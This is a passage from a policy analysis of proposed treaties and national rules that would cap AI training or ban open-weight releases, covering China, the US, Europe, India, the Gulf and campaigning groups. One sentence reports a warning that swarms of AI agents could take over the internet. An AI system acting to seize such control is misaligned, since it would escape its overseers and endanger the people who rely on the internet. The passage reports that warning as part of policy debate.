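The rules the ministry proposed on 16 October are much milder. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, including 23 in AI. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases of listed AI technology would need a licence, but companies would get one almost automatically, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Selling access through an API or an app would not need a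 licence.

Some of the criteria resemble those in the treaty drafts. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, mentions more than 10^26 FLOP of computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, with 2.8 trillion. It probably falls well short of the computation threshold, because a model with 104 billion active parameters would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rules would therefore affect K3 much more if a model has to meet only one criterion than if it has to meet all of them.

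Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the government finishes the rules. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then published their models. So the rules had not stopped open release by late October, but they had given the government a checkpoint before publication. If Beijing replaced the automatic licences with a real safety review, the rules would become a conditional ban on open release.

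The draft might even block some releases as it stands. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists both technologies separately from core language-model technology, which suggests officials mean specialised tools. But a general model that is good at hacking can do both, and officials might eventually apply the rules to it.

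CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models when it introduced its October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. Cheung and Wang expect China to release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive at home. However, Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, and Chinese companies have kept publishing such models.

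Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights. It had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed, so it was probably protecting its best product rather than responding to the start of a government clampdown. Companies could end the supply of leading open models for commercial reasons, whatever the government wants. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says the long-term viability of the companies' business strategies is uncertain and there is no guarantee that state support will continue.

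China might well accept a limit on the most dangerous models if it could set the limit itself. Beijing would find it much harder to let American inspectors approve Chinese training runs, as MIRI's November agreement requires. China also presents itself as a champion of poorer countries. Its 2025 plan favours governance through the United Nations, and the ministry has promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. Beijing would have trouble explaining to those members why it and Washington alone should decide which models they can have.

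### The United States wants American open models

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department looked into restricting open weights and advised against it for the time being. A July 2024 report by its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of risks and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models. A ban would therefore be compatible with the report if the evidence became strong enough.

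The NTIA was worried about rival countries as well as criminals. Its chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* warns that these countries could use open models for military and intelligence work and learn from how the models were built, which could undermine American controls on chips. The chapter's example was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Since then, Chinese companies have taken the lead in open models, and the US government now worries at least as much about Americans using Chinese models.

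President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models. It argues that they help startups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". A ban would remove that choice for models above the capability threshold.

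A treaty that also bound China would weaken the geostrategic argument, because the United States would no longer need its own open models to compete with Chinese ones. The other arguments would still apply, because they don't depend on what China publishes.

The American debate in 2026 has mostly been about Chinese models. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). This dispute could lead the United States to ban Chinese models but not American ones, and China would not sign a treaty on those terms.

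The Trump administration also dislikes the kind of institution most of the drafts would create. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Washington might accept a direct agreement with China more readily than a new world agency, and MIRI's two-member council is closer to such an agreement than MIRI's earlier draft was. But the council would still give a Chinese official a say over American companies.

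### What the two governments have agreed so far

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Taken literally, this goal is incompatible with open release. But China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

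In July, China hosted digital ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States. APEC (2026) reported that one of the five areas in the ministers' joint statement was "Investment and Open Source for Digital Ecosystem". The next day, a separate APEC forum on AI encouraged members to support open-source models and projects that "employ strong security assurance". A government could cite that phrase to argue for testing models before release, but it would be hard to read as support for a ban. APEC's statements are also not legally binding.

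Xi then visited Washington on 24 September. Asia Times expected the risks of advanced AI and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. On the day the summit opened, Hedlin wrote that policy on open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents in September. It mentions no agreement on open models.

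The incident channel could still help. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the two governments could use the channel to compare evidence before accusing each other. Any agreement on a capability threshold would probably require such shared evidence, since neither government is likely to accept the other's tests on trust.

### Europe's lighter rules for open models

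The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely, so a developer that publishes weights for research only does not qualify.

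This relief does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. The Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the Commission used this power before publication, the effect could be much like a conditional release ban.

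The EU would therefore need fairly small legal changes to join a treaty banning models that fail a test. A training cap would be harder, because the Act mostly does not apply to research and development before a developer puts a model on the market.

European politicians also want to depend less on foreign technology, and open models are only a partial solution. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a world of closed American models and open Chinese ones. It warns that adopting the Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependence with another.

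France has the most to lose in Europe because it has its own leading developer, Mistral. In 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the most general models. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France persuaded about 60 countries, including China and India, to sign a statement that AI should be open as well as safe. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

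MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped Mistral years ago. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, has 123 billion weights, so by the usual rule of thumb its training would have reached the cap after 1.4 trillion tokens, far fewer than leading developers use. France would probably want a limit high enough for Mistral to keep competing and a vote on any change to that limit, but MIRI's November agreement includes neither.

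### Who builds on published weights?

Digital sovereignty is a government's ability to control the digital systems its country depends on. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how it went from a niche concern to a priority for many countries. In *Where the Weight Lies* (Lawfare, 2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open-weight models would mean for digital sovereignty. For many governments, a ban would remove the starting point for their own models.

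*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of those. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and four did both. So 23 of the 40, or 58%, relied at least partly on weights someone else had published.

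Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, for example, develops the SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia and has built versions on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Xinhua (2026) reports that SEA-LION runs a chatbot on a learning platform for the whole region. Training a comparable model from scratch would cost far more, and a company selling a closed model might not care much about Burmese or Khmer.

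Building from scratch would not get a country out of a strict cap either. The rule of thumb gives these totals for three publicly backed models:

| Model | Country | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Switzerland | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| K2 Think (2025), counting only its Qwen2.5-32B base | United Arab Emirates | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion tokens | 3.5 × 10^24 |

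All three exceed MIRI's and Miotti's caps but fall below the EU's threshold and far below the 10^26 FLOP in China's draft. A treaty could ban the release of much stronger models without affecting any of them.

### India and the Gulf states

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint", and the government subsidises computing power for companies that train Indian models. One of these companies, Sarvam AI, published Sarvam-M in May 2025. It built the model on open weights from the French company Mistral, so a French ban on open release could have set back the project.

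India would probably object strongly to a treaty that let a few countries keep the best models. It has always refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it calls discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them. MIRI's November agreement would let two countries make the decisions and would leave existing closed models with their owners, and most of the best of those models are American. Miotti's treaty would at least apply the same prohibition to everyone.

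The United Arab Emirates both publishes models and depends on other countries' models. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi made Falcon, while a state-backed university and the Abu Dhabi company G42 built K2 Think from Alibaba's weights. Saudi Arabia has published an Arabic model, ALLaM. Open models bring both countries prestige and give engineers a reason to move there.

But the Gulf states also want huge data centres, and they need American permission to buy the best chips. Washington could make that permission conditional on joining a treaty. The Gulf states would probably stop publishing their strongest models to keep buying the chips, particularly if they could still sell access to those models. India has less at stake in any single chip deal and a longer record of resisting this kind of pressure.

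### Publishers and users want different things

China publishes models to gain influence and customers, and it would lose much of that influence if it stopped. Singapore wants a good model that it can adapt, and cares less about who publishes it. Singapore could therefore accept a ban on the strongest models as long as other good models stayed available, even if China could not.

The two main kinds of rule, release bans and training caps, would also affect countries differently. Under a release ban, American and Chinese companies could keep improving their closed models while countries that depend on published weights fell further behind. A training cap would stop the leaders too, so a country well behind them might prefer it, provided the cap was high enough to permit useful models and the leaders could not go on using stronger ones.

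China might also prefer a cap on computation to a release ban. Its chip shortage hurts it most when developers can make models more capable by using more computation, and a cap would limit the advantage of having more chips. A release ban would preserve the American lead in closed models and take away China's main way of competing with it. The United States has the opposite incentives, since a release ban would hurt its leading companies far less than a cap would. A treaty that combined the two might be fairer, but each government would have to give up what it most wants to keep.

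### What could a treaty offer in return?

The drafts offer members some compensation. MIRI's draft would let them keep running existing models on monitored chips and would make exceptions for uses such as medicine. Cass-Beggs and colleagues make sharing the benefits of AI an aim of their proposed convention. Under plans that include a joint international laboratory, members could use its models through a service.

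A service would give a poorer country access to a strong model without the cost of training it, and perhaps to a better one than anyone would have published. But whoever runs the service could cut the country off, as Fable's users found in June 2026.

In 1963, the United States agreed to supply nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a law that ended the deliveries, and India had to turn to France. After that experience, an Indian negotiator would probably not accept an American promise of permanent access to AI without some guarantee.

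Nuclear diplomacy also offers a possible precedent for a guarantee. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. The AI equivalent would be to keep copies of a strong model in secure data centres in several countries, so that others could take over if one host refused service. This would ease the fear of dependence better than any single provider could. However, every extra copy would give thieves another target, and a host government could seize the one on its territory. The laboratory might have to limit the arrangement to models whose theft would not be catastrophic.

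Money would also help. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, rich countries have contributed billions of dollars to a fund that helps poorer members replace the banned chemicals. A similar fund could pay for chips, local-language data and engineers. But a country that switched to a subsidised AI service would not own the model, whereas a factory that switched to safer chemicals owned its new equipment.

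Open weights do not provide full independence either. Lawfare compares China's models to the cheap telecom equipment China sold abroad two decades ago, because the weights are useless without chips, software and other technology. A country that downloads Kimi K3 can keep it forever, but it still depends on Moonshot for the next version. A good service is therefore more competitive with open weights than it first appears, at least for a government that expects to upgrade every year. Such a service would not reassure a government worried about sanctions or war.

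The easiest compensation to offer would be a high threshold. If the treaty banned only models that can cause catastrophic harm, countries could still share and adapt everything below that level, and most national projects would lose nothing at first. They would lose more as AI advanced, because a growing share of useful models would be above the limit. A promise of secure access could take effect once that happened.

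### What each government would have to change

| Government | Changes needed to sign | What might persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Make licences for open release depend on a safety test, and let others check the results | Limits on American closed models too, and fewer controls on chips |
| United States | Stop leaving release to developers, pass a law that applies to American and Chinese models alike, and accept some international oversight | Strong evidence that China has stopped publishing dangerous models |
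| European Union | For a release ban, require a pass before publication; for a training cap, pass new legislation | Strong models running in Europe under European law |
| France | Accept limits on what Mistral can train or publish | A threshold above Mistral's current models, and a vote on changes |
| India | Make an exception to "innovation over restraint" and allow inspections | Equal rights for all members, and access that no single country can cut off |
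| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Stop publishing state-backed models above the limit and register their chips | A dependable supply of chips, and freedom to sell access to their models |
| Countries that adapt others' weights | Rely on older or weaker base models, or on a shared service | A high threshold, money for local models, and guaranteed access to stronger ones |

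## How do campaigners hope to win adoption?

Campaigns to limit AI have collected tens of thousands of signatures and won over some of the people who build the strongest models, but as of December 2026, no government has agreed to a training cap or a release ban. Most of the campaigns want governments to slow or stop the development of stronger models. They don't ask for a release ban, though slower development would limit open release as a side effect.

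### Starting with two presidents

MIRI's staged plan begins with the United States and China and has six stages, which Scher and colleagues present as one hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration. They renounce some uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments set up secure channels, describe their most powerful systems to each other every year in confidence, and give notice of large training runs and deployments.
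3. They negotiate the training ban and the controls on chips and research, and test ways to check compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the extra time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. Governments allow it to be built.

The plan could fail at the start, because it depends on both leaders believing that the danger is extreme. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make the leaders act. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, but a president could easily dismiss a survey of opinions about a future technology. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025.

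Governments have made some progress since. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue at their September 2026 summit, and a round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Their new channel for reporting incidents belongs to MIRI's second stage, so the governments took that step without the declaration that was supposed to come first. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that people must keep it under control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

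The plan could also stall between the second and third stages. Each government gives up little in the first two because it decides what to disclose. In the third, the United States would have to negotiate away its lead in AI, and nothing in the plan forces either country to enter that stage.

None of the six stages includes a rule on open weights, but the promise to give notice of deployments might help. If publishing weights counted as deployment, the US government would hear about a model like Kimi K3 before its release and could at least object.

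### One lawmaker at a time

ControlAI meets legislators individually, explains the risk of extinction and asks them to support a public statement. It hopes that enough supporters will lead to a national law, and that governments with such laws will then negotiate a treaty. By December 2025, more than 100 British politicians had signed, including MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

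This is a good result for a small organisation. But the statement calls for binding British regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than the twenty-year halt to superintelligence in ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*. A member who signed it could vote against a training cap without contradicting it. The House of Commons alone has 650 members, and the government controls most of its time, so members' support could easily fail to produce legislation.

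Even a British law would not directly affect the main publishers of open-weight models, which are Chinese and American. Britain's influence would have to come from persuading other countries. It has some standing to do this, since it hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and runs the AI Security Institute.

Supporters of a slowdown also ask voters to write to their representatives. In the United States, a congressional office will probably record little more from such an email than support for AI regulation. A request about open weights would go unrecorded unless it named a particular bill.

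### Protests, petitions and polls

PauseAI relies more on public pressure. It proposes national pauses, then an international summit, and then a treaty that every UN member signs. The treaty is the weakest step, because almost no treaty includes every UN member, and a single country with enough chips could undermine a pause by refusing to join.

Protest has worked better on narrower issues. In June 2025, PauseAI's British branch demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing full safety information. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint. However, the complaint concerned a promise Google had already made, not a new limit.

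In September 2023, Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American branch, organised an early protest specifically against open release. Demonstrators gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to oppose what they called the "irreversible proliferation" of its models. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 the following April.

The largest petition came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The petition has no training threshold and does not mention open weights, which probably helped such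 different people agree on it. It also leaves governments to work out everything a treaty would have to specify.

Polls show broad support for caution, but the figures depend on the question. PauseAI says that 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause, but does not give the wording of the questions. In the Future of Life Institute's own 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That 64% includes both people who would eventually accept superhuman AI and people who never would. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of respondents supported keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, but someone who wants only modest rules could agree with that.

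None of these poll questions were about open weights. A person who wants safer AI might also want to run a private model at home, so the polls don't show whether voters would support a release ban.

### The people who build the models

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison reported 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

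The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter want the ability to slow down later. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they were not yet asking anyone to change pace, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. This makes the request easier to grant, but a government could pay for years of research into verification without ever agreeing to use it.

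According to the letter, companies don't slow down on their own because each fears that its rivals would carry on. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. An international agreement could solve this problem by binding everyone at once.

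The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the letter appeared only days after some of the same companies defended open weights. The two positions are compatible as long as published models are too weak to automate much AI research. Once published models can do so, anyone with the weights and enough chips could ignore an agreed pace, and the letter does not address this.

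Amodei went further on 12 September, warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Within nine hours, all four of the biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports. Amodei's plan had three steps:

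1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of development.
3. The United States seeks agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

The third step requires China to cooperate while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Under those conditions, China might agree to a channel for communicating about incidents, but it probably wouldn't accept a limit on its best models without getting something in return.

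The White House responded with a voluntary accord that is not legally binding, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

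*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for a binding American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and control over the general pace of progress. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

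A speed limit would need a matching rule on open release. If a company had to wait 60 days before using its new model for AI research but could publish the weights on the first day, its competitors could use the model for that research first. None of the five principles is specifically about open weights, although Amodei said in July that safety tests should apply to open and closed models alike.

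Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Amodei's support helps campaigners because the head of a leading AI company is hard to dismiss as ignorant of the technology, but it also lets opponents present any limit as a favour to Anthropic.

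### Passing a national law first

Miotti and Wasil, like Gladstone AI, wanted leading countries to regulate at home before negotiating a treaty. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have begun to regulate AI with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws don't limit open release. In June 2026, Amodei argued that it was time to go beyond transparency and regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical tests.

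By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They could affect open release in different ways:

| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on open release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model, but developers would have no fixed standard to meet before publishing |
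| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | A conditional release ban, if "release" includes publishing weights |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast abilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Publishers might be liable for copies they can't control, which could discourage release |

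The MONITOR Act comes closest to what a release-ban treaty would require of the United States. But all three bills depend on the government being willing to use its powers, and on tests that share the weaknesses of any capability threshold. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Parekh expects the rules to take shape in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. Any proposal that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. A treaty would be harder still, because it would need a willing president and, normally, two-thirds of the Senate.

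The step from a national law to a treaty is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Meanwhile, Chinese developers could take customers from American ones, which might push American companies to support a treaty that would hold their competitors to the same rules. Something similar happened with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing them in 1978, and by 1986 the American industry supported international limits. The Montreal Protocol followed a year later. But manufacturers expected to sell substitutes, whereas a company that gives away its model to sell chips or cloud services has no obvious substitute for open weights.

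Some campaigners have tried the courts instead. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A court might well decide that such a sweeping question belongs to legislators. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, and they don't include Moonshot or Amazon, which publish the strongest Chinese and American open-weight models.

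### Why do so few campaigns mention open weights?

| Campaign | Main request | Position on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A US–China agreement to cap training | None in the six stages; a separate list suggests joint standards |
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI, then a global halt to superintelligence | None in the British statement |
| PauseAI | A worldwide pause on training stronger models | No clause in its proposal, despite the 2023 protest |
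| 2025 superintelligence petition | A prohibition until there is consensus on safety | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools to slow automated AI development | None |
| Amodei | Testing and a controlled pace | The same tests for open and closed models |
| November 2026 lawsuit | A halt to developing the most advanced models | Directed at development, not release |

One reason is that these campaigns mainly fear superintelligence, which could be dangerous before anyone publishes it. On this view, a release ban would come too late. Amadori, who works at ControlAI, argues that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI globally, "not deployment".

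The other reason, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that campaigning for a ban would use up all of AI safety organisations' political capital and still fail, because supporters of open weights are numerous and convinced that they are right. The post reports that most of these organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that none is known to make them the centre of its activism. Some support policies that would prevent advanced open-weight models, but treat this as collateral damage. The post advises campaigners to admit when a policy would harm open weights.

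That advice seems right. If campaigners don't tell companies that publish models that a cap of 10^24 FLOP rules out their next release, the companies will notice anyway and trust the campaigners less. And if campaigners talk only about training, the treaty they win may still let companies publish their existing closed models, as MIRI's drafts would.

### Could Chinese regulators enforce it?

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". They would license large models, shut down dangerous training runs and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. Chinese regulators already have considerable power, but they use it when the Communist Party's leaders want them to. In November 2020, they halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Regulators with that power could stop a training run, but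 probably not one that the leadership wanted to continue.

Local officials are another weak point because the central government rewards them for growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials who are proud of their city's AI company might similarly help it hide a training run or pass a safety test.

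A treaty could rely on competent inspectors and outside checks instead of requiring inspectors to be independent. In China's civil nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites alongside Chinese agencies that answer to Party-led ministries. However, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which sites to offer for inspection. A training cap would need much wider access.

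MIRI's agreement depends less on Chinese regulators, because American inspectors would visit Chinese sites and American intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones. PauseAI would have an international agency do the checking, and that agency would need similar access. A release ban would be easier to check than either, since anyone can see whether a Chinese company has put a model on a public website. Secret inspections would still matter if the ban depended on a safety test, because a regulator under pressure could pass a dangerous model.

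China's reasons to comply could also weaken. It might accept limits today in exchange for advanced chips, but it will need those chips less once its own factories can make enough. *A Narrow Path* leaves much of this problem until after its initial treaty. Campaigners would do better to settle from the beginning what China would gain by staying in. They would do well to settle this for the United States too, because the regulators that Congress is considering would sit in the Commerce Department, under a president who might also change course.

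### What the landmine campaign had

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines is an encouraging precedent. Six organisations founded it in 1992. When talks at the United Nations stalled because they required consensus, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing countries to negotiate a ban separately. Fourteen months later, in December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty.

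AI campaigners could try the same approach. Britain or Canada could host the negotiations, and Miotti's draft would need only two ratifications to take effect. The landmine ban did a lot of good even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, because every country that stopped laying mines made its own land safer. But a treaty on open weights without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading publishers, and people everywhere could still download their models.

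Landmine campaigners could also show governments thousands of people who had lost legs, and generals could manage without the weapon. Campaigners against open release have few confirmed victims to show, and open models are useful to hospitals and businesses. Public disapproval of landmines influenced some countries that stayed outside the ban. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, but it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Several European countries that border Russia have since left the treaty, so even a popular ban can weaken when governments feel threatened.

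A better precedent for persuading the major powers may be the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Campaigners won it before any army had used such lasers widely, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined. It forbids countries to use or transfer the weapons, but lets armies keep lasers for other purposes, such as aiming. The closest equivalent for AI would be a ban on publishing models that an agreed test shows can help with biological weapons, since very few companies would lose customers by keeping that ability out of their models.
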